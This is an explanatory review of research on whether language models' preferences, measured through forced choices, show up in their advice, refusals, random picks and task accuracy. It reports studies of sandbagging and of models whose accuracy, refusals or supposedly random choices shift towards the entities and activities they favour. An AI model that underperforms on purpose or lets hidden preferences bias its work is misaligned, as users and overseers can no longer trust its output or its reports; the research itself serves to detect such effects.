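# Whether a Persona Seen in Forced Choices Also Shows in a Language Model's Ordinary Work

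## Personas, forced choices and work products

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer consistently when someone asks them to choose between two things. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model to choose between writing a poem and doing some accounting, changing the wording and order each time, and the model picks the poem nine times in ten. If a user then asks the same model for a quarterly report on a company's sales, does its preference for poetry affect the report?

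A model's preference for writing poems over reports carries over to its work only if its reports differ from those it would have produced without the preference, and differ in a direction the preference predicts. A dull report is not evidence of this, since quarterly reports are dull whoever writes them. Nor is the model writing better poems than reports, because its training may have left it better at poems, and it may choose them for that reason. Researchers can't observe the report the model would have written without the preference, so they need a substitute. They can compare the model with one that lacks the preference, or keep the task fixed and vary something the model favours. For example, they could request a report on the same sales figures twice, attributing the figures to a poetry press in one request and an accountancy firm in the other. The preference would have carried over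 if the poetry press reliably got the more careful report and nothing else about the two requests explained the difference.

In this report, a persona is the character a model presents through the traits, preferences and manners its outputs express. It may be the model's default, described in a prompt, or trained in by developers. A forced choice is a task in which the model must pick one of the given options, usually two. From many such picks, researchers can estimate a number for each option, called its utility, and use these numbers to predict later picks. A work product is something users ordinarily ask for, such as an essay, email, translation, piece of code or completed errand.

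A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked directly or in the abstract. A revealed preference is what its choices in concrete situations imply. Forced choices can yield either kind. Asking "Do you prefer poetry or accounting?" gets a stated preference, while giving the model two real assignments and letting it do one of them gets a revealed preference. But even a revealed preference comes from a situation where the model has to choose, and most users never offer a choice when they ask for work such as a report.

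A choice-only effect appears when the model picks or rates options but not in its other behaviour. A behavioural effect is a difference in what the model produces or does when nobody is asking about its preferences or traits. If the model picks poetry nine times in ten but writes equally good reports, in the same way, for both companies, the experiment has found a choice-only effect.

### Content, style and effort

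A model's taste for poetry could show in the content or style of a quarterly report, or in the effort the model puts into it. Content is what the text mentions or recommends, such as a suggestion that the company sponsor a poetry prize. The model's style might show the taste if it used a metaphor to describe a fall in sales where a plain sentence would do. Effort is how good the work is relative to what the model can do, and the model might check the totals less carefully than it would for a task it prefers.

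Research on human writing separates content from style. *The Language of Creativity* describes content as what a person says and style as how they say it, and treats style as the better guide to individual differences. *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* makes the same distinction. It adds that psychologists usually regard a person's use of language as stable over time and across situations, although longer samples vary more with context.

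Effort needs separate treatment because weak work can come from unwillingness or inability, and the text alone may not show which. According to *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, one reason questionnaires and tasks disagree about people is that questionnaires capture how people usually perform, while tasks capture how well they can perform when pressed. Similarly, a prompt that demands a model's best report could hide a difference in effort that a casual request would reveal.

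A result about a model's choice of content, its style or its effort is weak evidence about the other two. When a model translates a lease, the original fixes almost all the content and leaves a little freedom of style, but the model can still drop a clause or get a legal term wrong. A request for a restaurant recommendation, by contrast, has hundreds of defensible answers, and a diligent answer is hard to tell from a lazy one. A study that counts how often a model recommends vegetarian restaurants therefore does not show whether the model works harder for vegetarians. Finding equal quality in two sets of essays also does not show whether the essays recommend different things. Differences in style can also be mistaken for differences in effort, for example if judges picking the better of two reports favor livelier prose.

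### Three explanations of a gap

If the researcher finds no difference between the two companies' reports, there are three possible explanations. The model's preference may show only when it answers "poetry" to a certain kind of question, and have no influence on its work. The preference may influence some work but not these reports, because the sales figures, a house template and a two-page limit determine nearly everything in them. Or the preference may have changed the reports in a way the researcher missed, perhaps by counting words when the difference was in the choice of examples, or by comparing twenty reports when the difference was so small that detecting it would take two thousand.

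Psychologists use the term situational strength to describe how little room a situation leaves for individual differences. In a strong situation, the cues are so clear that nearly everyone acts alike. For example, daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red light. The evidence for this effect was inconclusive until recently. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered meta-analysis of social dilemmas, experiments in which people decide whether to cooperate, with 25,670 participants, and found that behavior varied less in strong situations.

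Judge's *The Person-Situation Debate Revisited*, a study of human jobs, is closer to the question of work products. It examined how well the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) predict job performance. All five predicted it better where the work was unstructured and employees could decide how to do it. Particular traits also mattered more in jobs that called on them, as extraversion did in jobs requiring social skills. How much room a trait has to show therefore depends on the trait as well as the task. For example, an email to an angry customer leaves plenty of room for warmth but almost none for a love of poetry.

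*A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures*, which compares people's reports of their own lapses with their scores on laboratory tasks, points out that some well-known tasks are bad at telling individuals apart because nearly everyone shows the effect strongly. This leaves little variation between people for other measures to correlate with. Scores for quarterly reports would have the same problem if almost every report got full marks, and they could miss a real difference in care.

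Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If an effect appears when they loosen the request ("write something for the staff about this quarter") and keep the same measure, the original task left too little room for it. If an effect appears when they apply a finer measure to the same texts, the original measure was too coarse to detect it. Collecting many more reports of the same kind can also reveal a difference too small to detect in the original sample.

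Showing that a preference has no influence is harder, because a null result could also mean that the task leaves no room for the preference to show or that the measurement misses it. Researchers therefore need a positive control, a manipulation known to change the output. For example, they could tell the model to write the report as a poet who resents figures, then measure the results in the same way. If the measurement registers the change, the task leaves some room and the measurement works, at least for differences of that kind and size. A preference that still leaves no trace then probably has little influence on this sort of work. If the measurement doesn't register the change, the experiment can't show whether the preference has an influence, and someone should read the texts side by side. Texts that barely differ suggest that the task leaves too little room, while clearly different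 texts with similar scores suggest that the measurement is missing the difference.

An instrument can pass a positive control that uses an explicit instruction and still be too coarse to detect a mild preference, because the instruction is a much stronger influence. A positive control also checks only the part of the apparatus it uses. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, a study of how much people explore their options, required two related questionnaire scales to correlate at .3 or more before the questionnaire data could be trusted. The scales correlated at .55, which is reassuring about the questionnaires but is no evidence about the behavioural tasks in the same study.

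### How well attitudes predict conduct in people

People's choices do not match their work perfectly, so it would be odd to demand that a model's do. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts the classic demonstration, which dates from 1934. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service at virtually every hotel and restaurant. Afterwards he wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all that replied said no. One objection is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple.

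Later studies avoided that flaw and still found little relation between attitudes and behavior. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating, then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes were virtually uncorrelated with their cheating. When Allan Wicker reviewed the literature in 1969, he found correlations rarely above .30 and often near zero, where 1 is a perfect correlation. He came close to recommending that psychologists give up the concept of an attitude.

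Most of them did not, and Ajzen and colleagues argue that the early studies had compared the wrong things. People can express a general attitude in many ways. One person who favours the church gives money and another organises a picnic, so any single act is a poor measure of the attitude. In a 1974 study of religiosity, general attitudes typically predicted individual behaviours poorly, but they correlated at .61 to .71 with the total of 100 self-reported behaviours. Prediction also improves when researchers ask about the act itself. In eight studies that varied only whether the attitude was general or specific, attitudes towards a specific behaviour correlated with it at .54, and general attitudes at .13. Ajzen and colleagues conclude that the two measures should match in target, action, context and time. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* lists this kind of match among the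 things that research syntheses on health behaviour have yet to test.

The poetry experiment is a bad match by that standard because it compares a general liking with one feature of one document. If models were like people in this respect, which is not a safe assumption, the expected figure would be closer to .13 than .54, and a single report would be nearly useless as a test.

Another explanation for the gap in people is that saying something is easier than doing it, but the human evidence goes against this. The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that LaPiere's hoteliers were moderately prejudiced, enough to refuse guests by letter but not enough to turn away a couple at the desk. On this view, the same attitude explains both responses, because refusing in person is harder. The explanation could also be applied to models, since answering "poetry" requires no effort. In a 2004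 experiment, however, some participants agreed to a hypothetical donation and then declined to make a real one, though their attitudes to donating were no less favourable than those of the people who paid.

Personality traits have a similar history. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, critics of trait psychology claimed from 1968 onwards that traits seldom correlate with behaviour above .30, or at most .40. The chapter argues that a correlation of .40 is not small. It is enough to predict which of two equally likely behaviours a person will show about 70 percent of the time, and the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments is only about .21. Single acts may also be more predictable than the critics thought. *How Stable, Really* summarises research by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which people repeatedly rated their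 own behaviour over the previous half hour. Behaviour varied more within one person than between people, yet traits predicted even randomly chosen moments well. Because people rated themselves, though, their self-image could have influenced both the trait and the behaviour measures.

According to the W. W. Norton chapter, expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks, tends to be steadier across situations than goal-directed behaviour. This gives some reason to look for a model's persona in its style before looking for it in its effort. The chapter also distinguishes absolute from relative consistency. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party is probably also the most talkative person in the queue. Likewise, a poetic persona probably won't write a poetic quarterly report, so a test should check whether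 its report is more poetic than those other personas write.

In people, personality traits correlate only weakly with writing. *Language of Perseverative Thoughts Predicts Emotion Regulation Strategy Choice* cites a study of 69,792 people in which no language feature correlated above .19 with any Big Five trait, so none accounted for as much as 4 percent of the variance. The closest human correlation for effort may be even lower. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of their own self-control correlated at .10 with their results on tests of mental control, though this may be partly because the tests are unreliable.

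### Who needs the answer

Forced choices are cheap to run and easy to score compared with watching a model carry out long tasks, so they appeal to auditors, who test models for harmful or biased tendencies. If the choices predict how a model behaves when it works, auditors can use them as an early warning. Otherwise, an alarming set of choices may mean little, and a harmless set may falsely reassure auditors about a model that goes on to send emails and change files. Some researchers hold that a single character produces everything a model writes. If so, tendencies seen in forced choices should usually appear in the model's other work too, but auditors need to know whether the theory is true before relying on it.

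The question also matters to developers who give a model a character, because they usually check the character in conversation and then sell the model for work. A company might want its assistant to be honest in every email and never joke in contracts, but it could not learn from a personality test whether the assistant will behave this way.

The question also matters to people who ask whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight. A preference that appears only when a model is asked about its preferences could be a habit of producing a certain kind of sentence. It seems more like something the model is disposed to pursue if it also shapes the model's work unprompted. Either result is weak evidence, because a verbal tic would appear in all of a model's work without being an interest, and a real preference may not affect the work at all. Many people who dislike accounting, for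 example, keep accurate books.

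## What forced choices measure

Researchers have to measure a model's preference before they can test whether it shapes the model's work. A single answer is a poor measure. A model asked twice whether it would rather have a kayak or a horse may give different answers, or may pick whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore ask about many pairs, many times, and look for a ranking that fits the answers as a whole.

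### From pairs to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models on a large scale. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models on them. Each prompt contained two outcomes and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B".

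Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of computation. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and used the answers to make a rough ranking. They then chose new pairs of outcomes that were close together in that ranking and had appeared in few comparisons. Comparing outcomes far apart in the ranking would have taught them little, just as chess organisers learn little by matching their best player against their worst.

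The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders and usually gave the model each prompt ten times, so they could measure a proportion instead of relying on a single answer. For example, if a model picks the kayak over the horse in 14 of 20 answers, the proportion is 70 percent.

The next step turns the proportions into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model from psychology which assumes that the appeal of an option varies from one occasion to the next around an average. Each option *i* has a mean utility $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the language model picks whichever option happens to appeal more at that moment. The probability that it chooses *i* over *j* is then

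$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number. The top of the fraction is the difference in utility, and the bottom is the combined spread of the two options.

Suppose that writing a poem has a utility of 3, checking accounts has a utility of 2, and the combined spread is 1. The difference in utility divided by the spread is 1, and since 84 percent of a standard bell curve lies below 1, the model should pick the poem 84 percent of the time. If its choices were more erratic, with a combined spread of 2, the same difference would give only 69 percent. Two options with equal utilities give 50 percent whatever the spread. A computer searches for the means and spreads that together come closest to reproducing all the observed proportions.

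Predictions depend only on the differences between utilities. Adding 100 to every utility wouldn't change any prediction, so a utility of 3 for poems doesn't show that the model likes writing them. It may dislike poems and dislike accounts more. To tell liking from disliking, researchers need to include an option that can serve as a zero point, such as doing nothing.

The formula has a thousand adjustable numbers, a mean and a spread for each of 500 outcomes, so it can match a lot of data without capturing any real pattern. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some of the pairs and check whether those utilities predict which option the model favours in the rest. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. A model that answered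 by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, while the largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

Some researchers use a simpler method, the Elo system from chess. Every option starts with the same rating, and after each comparison the winner takes points from the loser. The number of points depends on how surprising the result is. In the usual version, an option rated $R_i$ should beat one rated $R_j$ with probability

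$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of about 290 points corresponds to the 84 percent in the example above. Elo is easy to run, because it needs only one running number per option. In exchange, the final ratings depend somewhat on the order in which the comparisons took place, and the system has no separate measure of how erratic the choices about an option are.

Neither method shows why a model picked an option, and sometimes the reason is just the option's position. On certain pairs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" regardless of which outcome was labelled A, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have no way to decline. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the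 car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better.

This is good evidence that the order of the options determines the answer mainly when preferences are weak. The model may still have a preference in those cases, since a habit of answering "A" could override a slight liking for the car. The averaging removes such mild preferences, which is a problem when testing whether they carry over to ordinary work.

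### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Most of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as receiving a horse, could never happen to a chatbot. Anthropic has instead used choices between tasks. It published the first of these tests in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's behaviour and safety testing. The test was part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare.

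Anthropic's researchers generated tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact on the world. They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. After 75 rounds of comparison, they calculated an Elo rating for each task. The tasks included "opt out" options such as "Do nothing", and the researchers used the average rating of these options as the zero point. A task rated below zero was one the model would generally rather skip, which a ranking alone would not show.

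The clearest result was the model's aversion to harmful tasks, 87.2 percent of which fell below the opt-out baseline, compared with 7.9 percent of tasks with a positive impact. The model also preferred open invitations such as "Do anything you like" to specific assignments, and leaned slightly towards easier tasks. It had no consistent preference among topics or types of task. Four of the five top-rated examples that Anthropic printed were creative, including a monologue by a time traveller and a whimsical deep-sea animal, but five examples from the top of a list are weak evidence of how the model rated the average poem or report.

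In this test, the model is told to do the task it picks, so its choice is closer to a revealed preference than a bare "A" or "B" would be. But the ratings record only which task the model picked, not how well it did the task. The strong result, an aversion to harm, is the least useful for judging whether tastes carry over to work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this aversion would probably show in both choices and conduct even if no other preference did.

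In another experiment in the same card, Anthropic simulated 850 users and let the model end the conversation at any point. The model most often ended conversations involving requests for harmful or sexual content or violations of privacy, and was least likely to end those about coding, legal advice or the explanation of concepts. These results agree with the task ratings without forcing a choice at every step, but they are similarly limited because they are mostly about harm. Anthropic warned that the model's behaviour in such tests is sensitive to training and context, and that it had trained the model to be helpful to users, not to report accurately on its internal states.

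Later cards use larger sets of tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that section of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of the choices made by this model and the others Anthropic tested. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other model's. It was also the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that it favoured complex tasks with room to explore on its own. *Opus 4.8 Part 2* reviews the section on task preferences in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8.

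These correlations suggest that if Mythos Preview's choices reflect something that also governs its effort, it should do relatively better on open-ended tasks than its ability alone would explain. A ranking isn't enough to test this prediction, since a model may choose complex tasks only because it has learned that people value them more.

### How the format changes the answer

A forced choice doesn't allow answers like "I don't mind" or "it depends", and adding them can change the results completely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It measured each model's priorities first by asking the model to choose between two values in the abstract, then by giving it 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, each favouring some values over others. The dilemmas were based on questions like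 "Would you lie to save a sick child?"

Each method yields a ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They ran the comparison under three sets of rules:

- When the model had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the correlation was about 0.2.
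- When the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, agreement rose markedly. For the same Llama model, it reached about 0.7.
- When the model could give those answers to the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to near zero or below for many models.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 came from ranking the values using only the decisive comparisons. If a model answered "Depends" when weighing privacy against creativity, Mahajan and colleagues left that comparison out, so an arbitrary choice between the two no longer counted as a preference. The remaining abstract choices were presumably stronger, and they matched the dilemmas better.

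The correlations fell to near zero because discarding neutral answers to the dilemmas left too little to rank. Some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every scenario, and the researchers had to exclude models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time. Sixteen values make 120 possible pairs, so a model that is neutral on nine pairs in ten leaves only twelve decisive answers, which aren't enough to put the values in a reliable order. The fall therefore doesn't prove that models don't act on their values, and how they would behave in the situations described remains an open question.

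In the abstract questions, between 48.2 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral, so even the most decisive model ranked the values in only about half its answers. Ordinary work resembles the version with more options, because a user who asks for help with a difficult letter to a relative hasn't told the model to pick between honesty and kindness, and the model can look for wording that serves both. A forced choice between the two may record a priority that the model doesn't use when writing the letter.

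The format also affected which models looked consistent. Among the 16 models for which Mahajan and colleagues had general capability scores, more capable models showed better agreement under the second set of rules, with a correlation of 0.58, but there was no significant relationship under the other two. Including or omitting a "Depends" option would therefore change whether models appear to become more consistent as they improve.

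The researchers also put each model's own ranking of the values in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and ran the dilemmas again. If the abstract ranking guided the choices, this reminder might have made the choices match it more closely. Agreement improved modestly for a few models and got worse for many, including all the Claude models. This is only weak evidence against the ranking's influence, because a list of sixteen values is a clumsy instruction. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the same technique worked better in earlier research with three values than with six.

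Small changes to a scenario can affect a model's choice as much as the answer options do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about general principles and several concrete cases for each. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorsed the principle, then measured how often it chose in line with the principle in the concrete cases. The two frequencies differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

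GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a driverless car away from five pedestrians and into one, but not into two, although two deaths are fewer than five. It also agreed that employees should be paid according to what they contribute. When a colleague who contributed slightly less than others insisted on equal bonuses, the model chose self-interest as the explanation. When the scenario put the model in the colleague's place, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

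Some of these gaps are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. One general question was whether *people* put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, which is a factual question. In the concrete version, the researchers told the model that it was either Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. The model chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate. Someone who believed that men and women differ on this could give all three answers without contradicting themselves. The answers for Peter and Kate do reveal a gender stereotype, and when the researchers asked the model to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender.

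The general questions also failed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave neutral answers to 84 percent of them on average, even though the prompts demanded a choice, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The model did choose in the concrete cases, but an auditor who had only the general questions would have concluded that it had almost no preferences to study.

The answer format can change the results of a forced choice even when the options stay the same. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve options: the ten example tasks from the Claude Opus 4 card, an opt-out and an open invitation. In one version they answered in free text, and in the other they had to name one option in a structured answer. Each model preferred the same tasks to the opt-out in both versions, but the strength of the preferences differed, for some tasks by more than chance would explain. Both models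 often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, whereas the structured format produced a winner every time.

So a strong preference can keep its direction when the format changes, even if its size changes. This seriously limits the use of utilities to predict how a model behaves in ordinary work, because the size of a preference should determine how large an effect to expect.

### What a coherent ranking proves

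If utilities predict a model's choices on held-out pairs, the choices follow a pattern. This wasn't guaranteed, since the model could have answered at random or constantly contradicted itself. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that the pattern is robust within the forced-choice format. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities barely changed when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

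They go further and argue that large models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Their most direct evidence comes from questions that the models answered in their own words, such as which painting they would rescue from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking also has some bearing on answers that aren't a choice between "A" and "B". But the match is well short of perfect, and a question about which painting to save is still a question about preferences.

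A ranking can also be coherent without being the model's own. In the same research, Llama 3.3 70B answered the forced choices while playing various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Two sets of utilities can't correlate at 0.98 if either is mostly noise, so the model must have kept each role's preferences very steady. One sentence in the prompt was enough to set up those preferences. The ranking a model gives without such a sentence may also belong to a role, and it takes other evidence to show that the model plays the same role while writing a report.

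A simple rule could also produce a coherent ranking. A model that always picked the outcome most people would call nicer would prefer a fall in poverty to a kayak and a kayak to an asteroid. Its preferences would contain hardly any cycles, and its utilities would predict new choices well. But the model might use the rule only when asked to compare two outcomes. The ranking would then accurately describe an effect that appears only in forced choices.

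The results in *Utility Engineering* that alarmed the most people may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary work. To find how a model trades off lives, the researchers fitted a curve to its utilities for saving different numbers of people in each country, then looked for the numbers at which two countries' utilities were equal. On this calculation, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. The figure summarises answers to forced choices, and the experiment did not have GPT-4o allocate anything. The figure would predict discrimination in a task such as allocating medical supplies only if the same trade-offs operated there.

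The term "revealed preference" can obscure the difference between what a model chooses in a question and what it does in its work. In economics, the term usually refers to what people do when something is at stake, such as what they buy with their own money. In research on language models, it often means another multiple-choice answer. Mahajan and colleagues use it for the choice between two actions in a written dilemma, and Gu and colleagues for the choice of "A" or "B" in a concrete case. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices "stated" when they introduce the method and "revealed" when they test its robustness. A choice in a detailed scenario may well predict conduct better than an answer to an abstract question does, just as people's attitudes towards a specific act predict their behaviour better than their general attitudes do. But both are still answers to questions, and agreement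 between them doesn't show that the preference carries over to the model's ordinary work.

Mazeika and colleagues came close to testing ordinary work when they placed their questions after material from real software repairs, including a bug description, the relevant code and a patch. The models' utilities hardly changed, so the long technical context had little effect on their choices. The researchers did not test whether the preferences affected the patches.

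## Do stated preferences predict advice, refusals and task performance?

Researchers can test whether a model's preferences affect its behaviour by measuring each in a separate session and checking whether the two correlate. The sessions have to be separate because a model that has just ranked two charities still has its answer in context, and may later recommend the higher-ranked one only to stay consistent.

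Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran such a test on five frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They were interested in sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A model is unlikely to sandbag for its own reasons unless its preferences can affect its performance.

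The researchers chose 72 entities to which a person might donate, but did not publish the names. They asked each model which of two entities had "the most positive impact on the world", covering all 2,556 pairs five times in varying order, and turned the answers into Elo ratings. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of .91 to .92. As a check, they had the models sort the same names alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was nearly unrelated to the preference order, so the models were not just listing names in a convenient sequence.

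### Advice about donations

In a new session, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. Each model's advice closely matched its earlier ranking, with correlations of .94 to .98.

This matters to users, who ask for such advice and may not know that the model has a favourite. But it is a weak test of carry-over, because the advice question is nearly the same as the preference question. Both prompts name the same two entities, ask for one of them with no explanation, and include a statement that the matter is subjective. Slama and colleagues added that statement to the advice prompt because the models kept refusing, and they acknowledge that it may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. The preference question was also about doing good in the world, which is a sensible basis for choosing a charity, so a model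 that recommends the entity it thinks does more good is repeating the opinion it already gave.

The pairwise advice matched the pairwise ranking more closely than the models' single-list rankings did. This suggests that asking for advice was close to repeating the measurement, though the comparison is rough because one figure covers 72 entities and the other 36.

The researchers also had a user ask how to split $100,000 among 36 entities. The correlation was .80 for one model and .90 or .91 for the others. This task is somewhat less like the forced-choice measurement, since the model has to set amounts instead of choosing from a pair. But the model still had to rank the entities by merit, because the prompt asked for more money to go to "more useful" ones.

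### Refusals

Refusals can also reflect a model's preferences, although nobody asks the model to express them by refusing. For the results above, Slama and colleagues made the models begin their replies as if they had already agreed to help. They then repeated the pairwise donation questions without doing this and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations of .57 to .83. Questions with two low-ranked entities produced more refusals than adding the entities' separate effects would predict.

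These correlations describe each entity's total over hundreds of questions. For single questions, the ratings of the two entities explained only 5 to 31 percent of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the model. Human attitudes also predict total behavior over many acts better than they predict any single act.

The refusals could come from caution about controversy rather than dislike. Developers train models to be careful about controversy, so if some of the low-ranked entities were politically controversial, a model might both rank them low and decline to discuss them, without either causing the other. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation fairly well. Three of the five models appealed to neutrality in 27 to 30 percent of their refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities, but in only 1 or 2 percent for the most-preferred quarter. For the most-preferred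 quarter, these models nearly always said that the decision was a personal one.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Value Leakage* of refusals that probably don't come from dislike. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused to send it to Donald Trump's campaign and to a Democratic Party campaign fund in 47 of 50 runs each. The model seems to be following a rule about party politics, but counting its refusals as dislike would make it look strongly averse to both sides.

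### Choosing what to read

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) investigated model welfare by comparing what models say they like with what they do when left to explore. They reasoned that a single measure of a model's preferences is easy to dismiss, but several independent measures that agree are harder to dismiss.

The researchers first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three versions of the question 100 times each, and identified the most common themes. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. The researchers then built a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the themes the model had named most often, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. After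 a tour of all four rooms, the model could move around, read letters or wait. Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions, for a total of 90.

With no costs or rewards, the results depended on the model:

- Sonnet 4 started in the room with its favourite themes every time, and 54.7 percent of the letters it read came from there.
- Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its favourite themes and about 2 of each other kind.
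- The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 26 percent from the favourite room, where chance would give 25 percent.

In the second condition, the researchers charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the room of criticism. Opus 4 still read more letters on its favourite themes than on any other, while Sonnet 4 read about as many critical letters as favourite ones. In the third condition, they paid the models to enter the rooms, and paid most for the room of criticism. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 switched to the critical letters, and Opus 4 read only slightly more of its favourites (3.6 letters against 3.3).

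The results with coins are hard to interpret because the coins had no use beyond paying for entry and the models handled them badly. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. The condition without coins gives better evidence. In that condition, two of the three models acted on their stated interests, but they did so by choosing what to read. The models also answered every letter they opened, so comparing how well they answered the coding letters and the philosophical ones would have been closer to a test of their work.

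A model's preferences can also affect a choice that the user asked it to make at random. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a separate session, a user visiting Los Angeles with friends named two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. The more GPT-5.5 liked an activity, the more often it picked it, with a correlation of .82. The correlation fell to .53 when the model had access to a clock, which it could have used as a source of random numbers. Some bias remained because the model often checked the time before deciding how the number would determine its choice. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was .14.

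Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed this bias when they reasoned less, but not when they reasoned at maximum length. Betley and colleagues considered whether the models were simply choosing what would be best for the user. The stated preferences usually predicted the picks better than the models' ratings of user welfare did, but the two were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out this explanation.

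### Accuracy and effort

A model's accuracy is further removed from the forced-choice measurement than any choice between options. Slama and colleagues tested whether stated preferences predict accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to give the $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly. Every entity was paired with the same 9,427 questions, so none got easier questions than another.

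The table gives the correlation of each behaviour with the model's preference ranking. For refusals, a positive number means more refusals for less-preferred entities.

| Model | Pairwise advice | Lump-sum advice | Refusals to advise | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .91 | .57 | .15 | never refused |
| B | .96 | .80 | .76 | .55 | never refused |
| C | .98 | .90 | .83 | .64 | .69 |
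| D | .98 | .90 | .66 | −.24 | −.54 |
| E | .98 | .90 | .81 | −.10 | .23 |

Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain. Model D tended to be less accurate in those cases. Its result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, but met it on a second set of 3,270 questions. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided before the test that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

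The correlation of .64 reflects a very small difference in accuracy. Model C answered 88.9 percent of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5 percent for its most-preferred, a difference of six questions in a thousand. The correlation is high because each entity's accuracy is averaged over thousands of answers. This cancels out most of the random error, so even differences of a fraction of a point can closely follow the preference ranking. For Models B and C, mentioning a donation may have affected accuracy more than changing the recipient did.

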